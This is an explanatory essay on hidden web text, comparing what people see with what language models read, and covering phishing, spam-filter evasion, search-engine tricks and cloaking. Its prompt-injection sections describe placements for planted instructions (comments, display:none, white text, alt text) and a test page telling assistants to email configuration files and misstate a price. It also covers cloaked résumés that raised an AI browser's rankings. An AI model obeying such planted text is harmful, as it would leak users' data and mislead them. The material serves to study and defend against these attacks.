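# Hidden text on web pages: what people see, what language models read, and what models trust

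## How a web page reaches a person and how it reaches a language model

Hidden text on a web page is text in the page's file that a person viewing the page on a screen cannot see. Web designers have long used it, often for good reasons, such as providing labels for blind visitors or menus that stay folded until someone clicks on them. Spammers have used it to mislead search engines. In the past few years, large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun reading web pages on people's behalf, and many of these models receive text that those people never see.

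Whoever controls a page can use this gap to write text meant for the model. When that text is an instruction the writer hopes a model will carry out, security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a class of attack in which a model follows instructions embedded in untrusted outside content that enters its input during normal operation. Content is untrusted when its author has no authority to instruct the model. The attack is indirect because the attacker writes a page and waits for somebody else's assistant to fetch it, rather than talking to the model. The attack can do more harm when the assistant is an agent, a language model that can use tools to send email, run commands or make purchases.

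Whether a trick that fools people has a counterpart that fools a language model depends in part on the software that prepares the page before either reads it.

### From file to screen

A web server sends the browser a text file written in HTML, the markup language that labels each piece of a page as a heading, a paragraph, a link or an image. It also sends style rules, written in CSS, that set colours, sizes and positions. *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint* (Grigorik, 2014) divides the browser's work into five steps. The browser first parses the HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. It then parses the CSS into a second tree and combines the two into a render tree, which holds only what needs drawing. Next comes layout, which calculates the size and position of every box. Finally, the browser paints the boxes as pixels.

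Text can become invisible to a person at almost any of these steps. A comment, which is a note in the HTML for whoever maintains the page, enters the DOM and goes no further. A block with the style display:none is also in the DOM, but the browser leaves it out of the render tree. According to Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, text with the style visibility:hidden is included in the layout; the browser reserves space for it but draws nothing there. Text positioned thousands of pixels to the left of the page has a size and coordinates like any other text, but it is off the screen. White text on a white background goes through all five steps, and the browser paints every letter, but a person can't distinguish the letters from the background.

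A page can also display text that is not in the DOM. Kosaka gives the example of a style rule that puts the word "Hi!" in front of every paragraph. Visitors see the word, but a program that reads only the DOM misses it.

Nobody can tell from the HTML alone whether a sentence is visible. Visibility depends on the style rules, the layout and the order in which the browser paints overlapping boxes, so a program would have to do most of a browser's work to determine it.

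### From file to model

Most software that reads pages for a language model does only some of that work, or none. It fetches the page, converts it into a format that suits the model, and passes the result to the model.

The fetch is an ordinary web request, but the program making it can now ask some servers for a format other than HTML. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, describes one such service in *Markdown for Agents* (2026). A program that requests Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and lists, gets a converted copy of the page and an estimate of its length in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model takes as input, often a word or part of one. The main attraction is lower cost, since developers generally pay by the token. Search Engine Journal reports Cloudflare's own example, a blog post that came to 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown.

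Some tools put a second model between the page and the main model. The developer rhyannonjoy found that the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's API puts the page directly into the main model's input, whereas the coding assistant Claude Code had a separate model summarise it first. In Claude Code's setup, a hidden instruction can reach the summarising model without reaching the main model, which has access to the tools.

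Four page formats are common besides Markdown. Plain text is what remains after a program strips out the markup. Raw HTML keeps everything, including comments and style rules. A screenshot is a picture of the page as the browser draws it, so it comes closest to what a person sees. The accessibility tree is a structured list of headings, links, buttons and form fields that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. *WebWorld* (2026) calls this tree the de facto standard in research on text-based web agents, because it is much shorter than HTML and keeps what an agent needs to act.

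These formats treat invisible text very differently. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which sorts web agents by how they read pages, warns that agents working from the DOM may receive content that is hidden from people, off-screen or made less noticeable to them. The blogger Grace Kind demonstrated this with a small page whose styles hide its original text while a script draws the words "Not Found". ChatGPT's agent works from the rendered page, so it gets "Not Found", while Claude Code works from the HTML and gets the original text.

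The accessibility tree is harder to classify, because developers build it in different ways. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one wiki home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. Both text versions keep some information about appearance, by putting the word "visible" beside many of the elements. The text-based agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gets a tree that the software has already cut down to visible, clickable elements, which should keep out most hidden text. So only some models read text that people can't see, depending on how software converts the page for them, and their users seldom know how it does this.

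Developers usually choose how to convert a page for a model for reasons that have little to do with security. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 completed more web tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) compared formats for an agent that looks for fraudulent web addresses. HTML and Markdown performed about equally well, but plain text was a few points less accurate, probably because removing the markup also removes headings and links. If capable models work better with fuller formats, developers have a reason to use those formats, along with any hidden text they contain.

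### What a text extractor keeps

Cues about visibility disappear most completely in plain text. *PACE* (2026) makes the general point that the extractor determines which information enters a model's pipeline.

A program running inside a browser can read an element's text through two properties, textContent and innerText. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, explains the difference. textContent returns the text of every element, hidden or not, but leaves out comments. innerText takes styles into account and omits hidden elements, which forces the browser to recalculate the layout and can be slow. innerText can still return text that a person can't see, such as white text on a white background, because it has no rule about colour.

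Many extractors don't run in a browser. Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python library, has a function that extracts the text from a page's HTML. Khodayari and colleagues used this library to produce the plain-text pages in their experiments. The function skips the contents of script, style and template tags because people don't see them. It identifies what to skip by tag name, so it still returns a sentence hidden with white text if that sentence is in an ordinary paragraph tag.

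Beautiful Soup's text function also omits comments and alt text because of how it works, not because of a security policy. Beautiful Soup stores a comment as a special kind of string, which the function ignores. Alt text, the written description for people who cannot see an image, is an attribute inside the image tag, while the function looks for text between opening and closing tags. In the Beautiful Soup bug report *Some tags never contain 'text' per the HTML spec*, the library's author, Leonard Richardson, called the function "not very reliable" but "very popular".

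### A council page with six instructions

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, followed one page along this whole path. The page, which was online briefly in September 2026, imitated a local council's notice about bin collections. It listed a subscription at £52 a year, a second bin at £40, and collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. Saxton also included six instructions for any AI assistant that read the page. Together they directed it to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell the user that the subscription was free.

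Each of the six instructions was put in a different place. Five were invisible to a person looking at the page, and the sixth was a plainly visible note to AI assistants.

| Placement | Visible on the rendered page | Read aloud by a screen reader | Reached Saxton's assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No | No |
| Block with display:none | No | No | Yes |
| White text on white | No | Yes | Yes |
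| Alt text of an image | Only if the image fails to load | Yes | No |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | No | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comment and the alt text never reached a model. The other four instructions arrived as ordinary page text, just like the collection days. A person reading the page saw that the subscription cost £52, while the model received both that price and, a few lines further down, a request to say that the subscription was free.

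Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run configured like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and acted on none of them. Saxton then checked for side effects and found no new files, tasks, sent emails or extra agents.

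This result is encouraging, but it comes from one page and one home system whose owner was expecting trouble, and several of the requests were extremely blatant. Saxton doesn't rely on it, because a refusal the model chooses is "a behaviour, not a control". Saxton's system instead runs a small program before every tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks any call that would write, send or run something for the rest of that session, whatever the model has concluded about the page.

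An earlier experiment had quite different results, partly because of the page format. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 web pages, half of them clean and half carrying an instruction placed in one of eight ways. They gave two models both the full HTML and the visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Judging the summaries by hand, they found that the instruction worked on 41 of 140 pages (29%) with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and on 22 of 140 (16%) with Google's much smaller Gemma 9B. Instructions in comments accounted for 12 of the successes with Llama and 7 with Gemma. The same placement failed with Saxton's assistants because their extractor removed comments.

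Format is only part of the explanation. Both models are well behind the current ones, and the instruction that Verma and Yadav give as an example asked for a summary in the voice of a pirate, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to mail out someone's files. All the successes came from comments, meta tags (descriptions in the head of the page that browsers don't display), transparent blocks and hidden scripts. It is unclear why alt text and display:none blocks produced none, since the full HTML contained them too, but being in the input was evidently not enough for an instruction to succeed.

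### Tokens, influence and role tags

Once the page is in its final format, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. These don't include colour, size or position unless the format states them in text. In raw HTML, the style rule may be among the tokens, and a model could in principle infer from it that no person would see the sentence. Plain text contains no such clue, which may be why Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed injected instructions more often in plain text than in the other formats.

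A person skims. The eye lands on a headline and a price and passes over the rest, so that a good part of what is visible goes unread. A language model has no equivalent of looking away. Every token in its input enters the calculation. What varies is how much difference each one makes, and in most current models that depends heavily on a mechanism called attention. As the model processes a given position in the text, it computes a score s for each token that it can draw on and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

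weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Three tokens with scores of 5, 2 and 0 would get weights of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The third token's weight is small but not zero, because the exponential function is always positive. A model repeats this step many times with different scores, and a token's effect depends on the information it contributes as well as its weight. A hidden sentence in the input can therefore leave no trace in the answer, or it can dominate the answer. The scores depend on the content and position of the tokens and on what the model learned in training. The white color a browser would give the sentence affects the scores only if something in the tokens reveals it.

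Models can't rely on appearance to separate instructions from other text, so developers mainly use role tags. The software around a model assembles its input from several sources: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, tool results, and the model's own earlier output. A role tag marks which of these sources a stretch of text came from. Text from a web page is normally tagged as a tool result, and developers train models to treat tool results as information, not as orders.

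This arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that developers may assemble the model's input carelessly. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", notes that vulnerable applications often paste untrusted content straight into the user's message, where it carries the user's tag. The second weakness is more fundamental. According to Khodayari and colleagues, many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism for keeping the two apart. A tag gives the model a strong hint but doesn't enforce the separation, and researchers have to find out by experiment how far a model relies on the tag rather than on how the text sounds.

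### Hidden text with an honest purpose

A good deal of hidden text is there to help people, so discarding everything a person can't see would also remove useful text.

WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users*, a guide from a web accessibility organisation, gives typical examples. Sighted visitors can recognise a search box from its position and the button beside it, but blind visitors need a label such as "Search terms", which the designer may add so that only screen readers pick it up. WebAIM's own pages place the hidden words "You are here:" before the trail of links that shows where a page sits within the site. WordPress' *The CSS class screen-reader-text* shows how a designer can add a few invisible words to a "Read more" link to say what there is to read, which helps people who hear the links without the surrounding text.

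To hide a label visually while keeping it available to screen readers, WebAIM recommends moving it 10,000 pixels to the left and shrinking it to a single pixel. It advises against display:none for this purpose because that style also hides text from screen readers. Designers use display:none for content that nobody needs yet, such as a collapsed menu or an answer that unfolds under its question. Saxton's one-pixel instruction used the same shrinking method but was also marked as hidden from screen readers, so neither sighted readers nor screen-reader users would encounter it. That combination looks suspicious, although designers sometimes hide decorative elements from screen readers too.

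Search engines ran into the same difficulty, and Google judges hidden text by its purpose. Its spam policies prohibit white text on a white background, text positioned off-screen and text of zero size when the sole aim is to manipulate search engines. They permit accordions, tabs, tooltips and text meant for screen readers. The rule is sensible for a company that can investigate a site and send a case to a human reviewer. It is much less useful for an extractor, which has a fraction of a second to process a page and no access to the intentions of whoever hid the text.

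The two versions of a page can also differ without anyone intending to deceive. The Content Wrangler's *When AI Can't Read Your Page, It May Read Your Metadata Instead* describes a company whose visible page addressed a broad market, while its metadata (descriptive text in the page's file that browsers don't display) presented it as serving small and medium-sized businesses in Europe. Claude retrieved the metadata. Somebody probably wrote that description once and then forgot about it.

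### Three questions to ask of every case

The claims "hidden text fooled the AI" and "the AI wasn't fooled" can each mean several things. Three questions help separate these meanings, and they apply to people, spam filters and language models.

Text reaches a person if the browser draws it where they could make it out, and it reaches a model if it is still present after fetching and conversion and is among the tokens. Four of Saxton's six instructions reached the assistants, but only the visible note would have reached a person.

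**Did the reader take it in?** People can overlook text in plain sight. For a model, the test is whether the text had any discernible effect on the output, even if only a warning. The instructions had such an effect on Saxton's assistants, which listed all four. If a summary of one of Verma and Yadav's pages showed no sign of the instruction in the alt text, the model may have given it almost no weight, or may have registered it and carried on with the task.

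Text on a web page gains authority with a person who believes it or does what it asks, and with a language model that treats it as though the user or the developer had written it. None of Saxton's instructions gained authority.

Researchers usually report a single figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected instruction asks. An attack succeeds only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so a low rate can mean that the model is resistant or that the extractor dropped the text. If a developer switched the model to raw HTML, the rate would stay low only if the model was resistant.

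## Phishing pages and the cues people fail to notice

Phishing means imitating a trusted organisation in a message or web page to get people to hand over passwords, card numbers or other private information. About twenty years of phishing experiments have given researchers a fairly detailed picture of how people decide whether to trust a page.

Phishing involves two kinds of deception. Either the screen doesn't show the information that would expose the fraud, or it does and people overlook it or don't know what it means. Suppose an attacker sends an email in which the words "Log in to your bank" link to a fake site. The email doesn't display the link's destination. Once the fake page loads, the address bar shows its real address, and the attacker then depends on people overlooking or misunderstanding it.

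Hidden text on a web page is a case of the first kind, but the phishing studies are mostly about the second.

### A bank with two v's

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 students and staff at a university to judge 19 websites, 7 genuine and 12 fake. Nine of the fakes were copies of real phishing sites, and the researchers built the other three using more advanced tricks. The participants knew that some sites would be fake and could click around each one for as long as they liked. On average they judged 11.6 sites correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 they would have got right by calling every site fake.

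The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's home page at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Seventeen cited the page's content as a reason for their judgment, including two who thought its animated bear would take a lot of effort to copy. Six clicked on the logo of VeriSign, a company that vouched for websites' identities, and got a genuine VeriSign page about the real bank. One customer of the bank accepted the fake despite having expert security knowledge and checking all the browser's indicators. Of the two participants who recognized the fake, only one noticed the double v. The other noticed an outdated date.

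Five of the 22 participants (23%) ignored the browser's security cues and judged sites by the content of the page. One explained, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there." These five had the lowest scores in the study, between 6 and 9. At the end of the session, the browser displayed a warning about a site's certificate, the digital document that ties a site to its address. Fifteen participants clicked "OK" without reading it.

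The sample was small and came from one university, so the percentages are rough. The participants were looking for fakes, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home. For the same reason, as Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment couldn't measure how often people miss a cue because they are thinking about something else.

### Logging in without the usual signs

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tried to measure whether people notice when a security cue is missing. They recruited 67 customers of a bank that showed each customer a picture they had chosen above the password box at every login. The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in if the picture was missing. An attacker's copy of the site wouldn't have the right picture, so its absence was supposed to reveal the fake.

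The participants did ordinary banking tasks on a laptop whose software removed the signs of safety one by one. First it removed the padlock and the "https" at the start of the address, which indicate an encrypted connection. Next it replaced the customer's picture with a maintenance notice in which "maintenance" was misspelled. Finally it replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning. Some participants used their own bank accounts, while the others played the role of a doctor with a test account.

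| What changed | Everyone who entered a password | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The warning page stopped far more people than the missing signs did. People may respond better to a page that blocks their way than to a missing sign, but everyone encountered the three changes in the same order, so some may have grown suspicious by the end. Role players took more risks than people using their own accounts, and 22 of the 35 role players went past the warning. Many later studies also use role play, so they may exaggerate how careless people are with their own money.

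The draft paper drew quick replies. Shostack + Friends Blog's *More On Secure Banking* (2007) pointed to three, including one titled "Bad Studies, Bad!" The most detailed was Andrew Patrick's *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007). Patrick liked the research but thought it overestimated how often people would ignore the indicators in real life, because participants in experiments try to please the experimenter, concentrate on finishing the task and tend to obey authority. The task in this study was to bank online in a Harvard classroom, and anyone who refused to log in would have failed it. Patrick also noted that three people had declined to take part because of privacy concerns, and that another five who said they had forgotten their login details might have had the same concerns. Patrick proposed giving participants a different main task, such as drawing up an investment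 plan, with the bank login only an incidental step.

Selection can't explain much of the result, because even if all eight had used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have typed their passwords. Allan Schiffman, who worked with Dhamija and had reviewed the paper, replied that people forget passwords, and that people who worry about privacy don't necessarily watch for security indicators.

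The pressure to obey is a better objection, particularly to the figures for the picture and the warning page, which anyone paying any attention could hardly have missed. It is less convincing for the padlock, because none of the 63 mentioned its absence when asked whether they had any difficulty with the task. If people had noticed and carried on out of politeness, a few would probably have said so. Another commenter pointed out that the pictures might be worth having even if they stopped only 8% of customers from logging in to a fake site, because they cost the bank so little.

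### Letters that look alike

Anyone who looks closely can see the double v in bankofthevvest.com. Some look-alike addresses are much harder to spot because they look identical on screen to the real ones.

Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is number 1072, but most fonts draw the two identically. A domain name (the part of a web address that identifies the site) spelled with the Cyrillic letter is therefore a different name, which an attacker can register and use for a copy of the original site. In *The Homograph Attack*, the web page accompanying their 2002 article, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher showed that this was possible by legally registering a version of microsoft.com with Russian letters in it. They printed the false name beside the real one and asked readers whether they could tell the difference.

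The internet's naming system converts such names to a code called Punycode, which uses only plain Latin letters, digits and hyphens. A browser can display either the readable name or the code. Browser makers added checks for suspicious names, such as those that mix alphabets. Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017) describes how Chrome, Firefox and Opera still failed to flag an imitation of apple.com, written entirely in Cyrillic, that a security enthusiast named Xudong Zheng had registered. According to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026), many email programs still show the readable form of a sender's domain, so a false address can look exactly like a real one.

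Checks on alphabets don't help when the attacker uses ordinary Latin letters. WeLiveSecurity's *Spoofed URLs homograph attacks revisited* (2015) describes how the security researcher Paul Moore registered a Lloyds Bank address with two capital I's in place of the L's and bought a certificate so that the site displayed a green padlock. The padlock correctly indicated that the browser had an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar, which Moore did own. Many people took a padlock to mean that a site was honest, and in 2023 Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral settings icon.

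Browsers also began to highlight the domain within a longer address so that people could pick out the part that matters. This helps only people who look at the address and know the right domain. *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021) describes an online test in which 153 people judged addresses correctly 65% of the time with highlighting, 83% with a short summary of the warning signs, and 93% with a full report. However, judging addresses was their only task, and few people would read a full report before opening a link at work.

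### Windows drawn inside a page

A browser reserves part of the screen for its own controls, including the address bar and the tabs. The page controls only the area below, but it can display anything there, including a picture of another browser window.

Many sites let visitors sign in with an account from a company such as Google, typically by opening a small window for the password. A fake site can instead draw an imitation of that window inside its own page, with a title bar, buttons and an address bar. The attacker chooses the address shown there and receives any password the visitor enters. The real address bar, at the top of the screen, still shows the attacker's domain. Dhamija and colleagues built a similar fake, which placed an imitation of the browser's address bar and security indicators around a copy of PayPal. It fooled 81% of participants, and those it fooled rated their confidence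 at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

Attackers used to make imitations with separate windows that lacked the browser's normal frame. *The Game of Phishing* (2015) reports that browser makers had blocked these windows, but that a box inside the page could still pass for a window. The security researcher mr.d0x described this version in 2022 as a "browser-in-the-browser" attack. *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT* (2023) included a working example, written by ChatGPT, in the style of a Mac window. Users can check for a fake by trying to drag the window past the edge of the page, which only works with a real window, but people are unlikely to try this unless they are already suspicious.

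Password managers do better here because they ignore how the page looks and compare the site's actual domain with the one they have stored. 1Password says its software won't fill in a password when the two don't match. The company also says that users may not understand why and may paste the password in themselves, so it has added a warning for when they try.

### Invisible buttons

In a clickjacking attack, the attacker's page loads a genuine website in a completely transparent frame. The attacker positions the frame so that a button on the genuine site, such as "Confirm payment", lies exactly over a harmless-looking button on the visible page, such as "Play video". When a visitor tries to play the video, the browser sends the click to the transparent button because it is on top. If the visitor is already logged in to the genuine site, the payment may go through.

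This is a pure case of the first kind of deception, since no amount of attention to the screen would reveal the button. The main remedy also works whether or not the user is paying attention. Browsers now let a website forbid other sites to load it in a frame, which blocks the attack, but each website has to turn this setting on itself.

*Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020) tested an attack on the permission boxes that the browser itself displays, using 120 students, none of them security experts. The attack relies on timing. Someone who is clicking quickly when the browser asks for permission to use the camera may hit "allow" before reading the question. At the time, Chrome had a safeguard against this on desktop computers, but Safari and the mobile version of Chrome had none.

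### How people fare now

People still do badly at spotting phishing in the laboratory. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025), in *URL Inspection Tasks*, had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an office worker clearing an inbox. The American participants each received 14 emails, 3 of them phishing. Those without any special help fell for 74.5% of the phishing emails. They fell for misspelled domains most often, at 79.2%, and 91.3% fell for an address with "googie" in place of "google". Addresses that put a familiar name in the wrong place were almost as effective. In paypal.com-login.com, for example, the actual domain is com-login.com, so people can read the whole address correctly and still not realize that it doesn't belong to PayPal.

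Lain and colleagues then tested exercises that made people do something with the address before the site would open. A page that displayed the address again and asked for confirmation reduced the overall rate to 57.2%. When participants had to retype the domain, the rate for misspelled domains fell from 79.2% to 17.1%. Many never noticed the misspelling, but they typed the correct spelling of the name they thought they had seen, and the software, which can compare the two exactly, warned them that they didn't match. Retyping takes about ten seconds per link. The exercises as a whole also made people more suspicious of legitimate emails. They reported 16.9% of those with links, compared with 8.6% in the group without help.

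People may look at the right part of the screen and still fall for a phishing email. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) gave 115 university students and staff a simulated inbox containing four phishing emails, and all but one person fell for at least one of them. Among the 78 participants with eye-tracking data, those who looked at the sender's address were less likely to be deceived. The study found no evidence that looking at the real web address in the browser helped, and people who paid attention to the wording of a link were more likely to be deceived.

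Aids built into mail programs have also had disappointing results. In *Lending a Hand*, Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues (2026) tested several with 453 people. Participants who used the aids liked them and considered them helpful, but judged emails no more accurately than the group without them.

Figures from real workplaces are much lower. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the message. That is still about 3,600 people clicking, and an attacker may need only one. Their preliminary survey results suggest that the type of warning sign in an email made no difference. Some employees presumably never opened the email, and Lain's participants were playing a role in which following links was part of the job, so the gap between 7% and 74% doesn't mean that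 Walmart's staff are ten times as careful.

AI has made phishing emails more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated emails for suspiciousness without knowing that the study was about AI-written phishing. Those who saw real phishing emails aimed at particular people rated them clearly more suspicious than harmless emails, while those who saw emails that a language model had written for the same purpose rated them slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones.

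AI-made web pages are less impressive so far. In *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 61 people compared AI-generated copies of login pages with the originals and rated their similarity 2.02 out of 5 on average. The copies usually contained the brand's name, but only 18.2% had a recognisable logo, compared with 42.2% for the ready-made kits that criminals use. These results may understate the risk, because the raters had the genuine page beside the copy, which a victim doesn't, and the models tested included GPT 4.1, which is far behind current ones.

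### Appearance counts for more than identity

People mostly judge who is behind a web page by how it looks, even though browsers can establish which domain it came from. *You've Been Warned*, a study of browser warnings, cites research by Fogg and colleagues that found a site's "look and feel" was often the most important factor in gaining a user's trust. In *Deceit and Deception*, a large user study, people rated false addresses such as www-wellsfargo.com as highly authentic when the address matched the page's content. Logos of outside organisations that appeared to endorse the site raised the ratings further. Signs of an encrypted connection had some effect, but much less than a plausible address. Too much emphasis on security made a page look less authentic.

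People pay some attention to identity. They judge whether the address looks right, as they do with the rest of the page, and checking the sender did help Zhuo's participants. But people rarely verify identity, and a good imitation can convince them more easily than a plain original. In Dhamija's experiment, 17 of the 22 participants decided that a genuine page of the stockbroker E*Trade was fake. The page had an encrypted connection, but it was a simple mobile page without graphics, at another company's address. The address was a fair reason for doubt, but several participants said they distrusted pages like this because they had so few pictures and links.

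## Text hidden from people to mislead spam filters and search engines

People judge a page mostly by how it looks, but spam filters and search engines used to work from the text in the file and mostly ignored how it would look on a screen. Spammers exploited this long before large language models existed, by writing text that only the software would read.

### Letters with no size

*ZeroFont phishing attack can bypass Office 365 protections* (Paganini, 2018) describes phishing emails that the security company Avanan found in June 2018 getting past Microsoft's filter. The filter looked for mismatches between an email's wording and its sender. For instance, an email with an Apple copyright notice should come from apple.com. The attackers broke up such phrases by inserting random characters with a font size of zero.

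Avanan's account, now online as Check Point's *ZeroFont phishing attack*, describes one such email. The recipient saw a routine notice about an Office 365 storage quota. The filter processed the plain text regardless of font size, so it received a jumble that didn't contain "Microsoft". Avanan called this "a very old technique" that spammers had largely given up. Attackers had revived it to confuse the language analysis in Microsoft's newer filter.

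In the second half of 2024, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, saw a rise in emails that use hidden text to mislead spam filters. In January 2025 it published a report on the practice, which it calls hidden text salting. The salt is the irrelevant text the attacker mixes in.

One of the emails imitated the bank Wells Fargo. According to iHLS's *How Hackers Use Hidden Text in Emails to Bypass Security Filters*, the name looked something like this in the file:

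WEqcvuilLLS FAroyawdRGO

The lower-case letters are the salt. The attackers put them in boxes with zero width, set to hide anything that spilled out. The mail program drew WE right next to LLS and FA right next to RGO, so the recipient read WELLS FARGO. A filter that only strips out the markup keeps all 22 letters. If it then searches for "WELLS FARGO", it finds no match, so the email doesn't trigger a rule against messages that name the bank but come from somewhere else.

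Salt can also add words instead of breaking them up. An English phishing email impersonating the retailer Harbor Freight contained French words hidden with display:none, and Microsoft's filter recorded the email's language as French. This could help an email evade checks that depend on language. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a follow-up with data to mid-2025, includes an email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield with an invisible line offering "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!" Other attackers split brand names with invisible Unicode characters.

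Cisco Talos also searched about a month of email for styles that can hide content, and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. The comparison is rough because the sample wasn't random (customers had reclassified the emails) and the count included invisible tracking images and alternative layouts for phones. Both are common in legitimate marketing, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block a lot of newsletters.

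### Keywords for search engines

White-on-white text was a search trick 25 years ago, as Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. If a search engine matches searches to the words on a page, adding popular search terms gets the page shown more often. Hiding the terms keeps them from putting off visitors. In *SEO Mistakes*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts posted a real list of nearly hidden keywords that included "wedding gift idea", "small fish tanks", "texas gifts" and "betta fish".

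The trick worked on Google because its software had traditionally looked only at the raw text that a server sent back, as the company explained in *Understanding web pages better* (2014). In October 2003, a member of the forum WebmasterWorld (2003) proposed that Google draw each page as a browser does and index only the text that appeared. The member didn't want Google to use this method to look for cheats. A search engine that ignores invisible text doesn't have to work out why somebody hid it.

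Google was working on detection around the same time. *Google invisible text hidden links* (2013) describes a patent by Fritz Schneider and Cutts that goes back to a 2003 filing. Their system examines the size, position, colour and layering of the elements on a page. In one example, a site owner marks text as a heading, which a search engine would treat as important, then uses a style rule to make it about one pixel high.

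*Hidden Text Detection for Search Result Scoring* (Ciccolo and Flaster, 2016), a later Google patent, describes software that compares a page's DOM with its render tree, the part that the browser will draw, and treats any text found only in the DOM as hidden. White text on a white background appears in both, as does tiny text, so the software also checks for letters that match their background and fonts below a minimum size. The search engine then gives hidden text less weight when it chooses the short extract to show under a result. The inventors were worried about ordinary drop-down menus turning up in these extracts as well as about deception. The patent doesn't prove that Google used this exact method.

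In May 2014, Google announced that its indexing system had been rendering a substantial number of web pages much as an ordinary browser would. It seems to have done this mainly because many sites now used scripts to produce their content, which the old system missed. That October, *Updating our technical Webmaster Guidelines* (2014) asked site owners to let Google's crawler (the program that collects pages for the index) fetch style rules and scripts as well as text. Software that can render a page can also detect which of its words are visible.

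Google has since said that it ignores blatant hidden text, such as black letters on a black background, and that a site won't outrank others because of it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page* quotes a Google representative saying that some useful sites hide text like this by accident.

Google (2007) told site owners to avoid hidden text and hidden links, and its current policies still prohibit using them to mislead search engines. The policies list white-on-white text, off-screen text, fully transparent text, text behind an image, and links attached to a single hyphen. Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. In May 2026 Google added that the policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that this extended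 existing rules rather than creating new ones.

### Two pages at one address

In cloaking, a server sends search engines a different page from the one it sends people. Google's example is a site that gives the crawler a page about travel destinations and gives people a page about discount drugs. Comparing a page's source with its rendered version doesn't reveal cloaking, because neither page has to contain hidden text.

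The server can recognise a crawler by its user agent (a line in each request that names the program making it), by whether the request comes from a data centre, or by whether the visitor runs scripts. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, points out that phishing sites use cloaking the other way round, sending a harmless page to security scanners and the fake login page to people. To detect either sort of cloaking, an investigator has to request the page again while posing as a different kind of visitor.

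Paywalls are an exception. Google lets a site charge readers for an article that Google's crawler gets free, provided the crawler receives the same text as a paying reader.

Well-behaved AI crawlers, including OpenAI's, often identify themselves in the user agent, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). This lets site owners turn them away, but it also makes it easy to show them a different page from the one people see. Agents that operate a real browser are harder to recognise. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven of them book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one, while the researchers' own system caught all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A site that relied on this behaviour would have to wait for the agent to do something before switching pages.

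*Whose Agent Are You?* reports that some sites already send misleading content to bots they detect, to stop others from copying their material. But a user whose assistant fetches the page still gets a wrong answer.

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) shows that a web page can raise a job applicant's ranking by giving AI systems different text from what people see. SPLX, a company that sells AI security, wrote résumés for five invented applicants and put each on its own web page. Four pages were the same for every visitor. The fifth, for Natalie Carter, showed AI systems grander job titles and extra leadership claims. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When given the versions that people would see, it gave her 26 and ranked her last.

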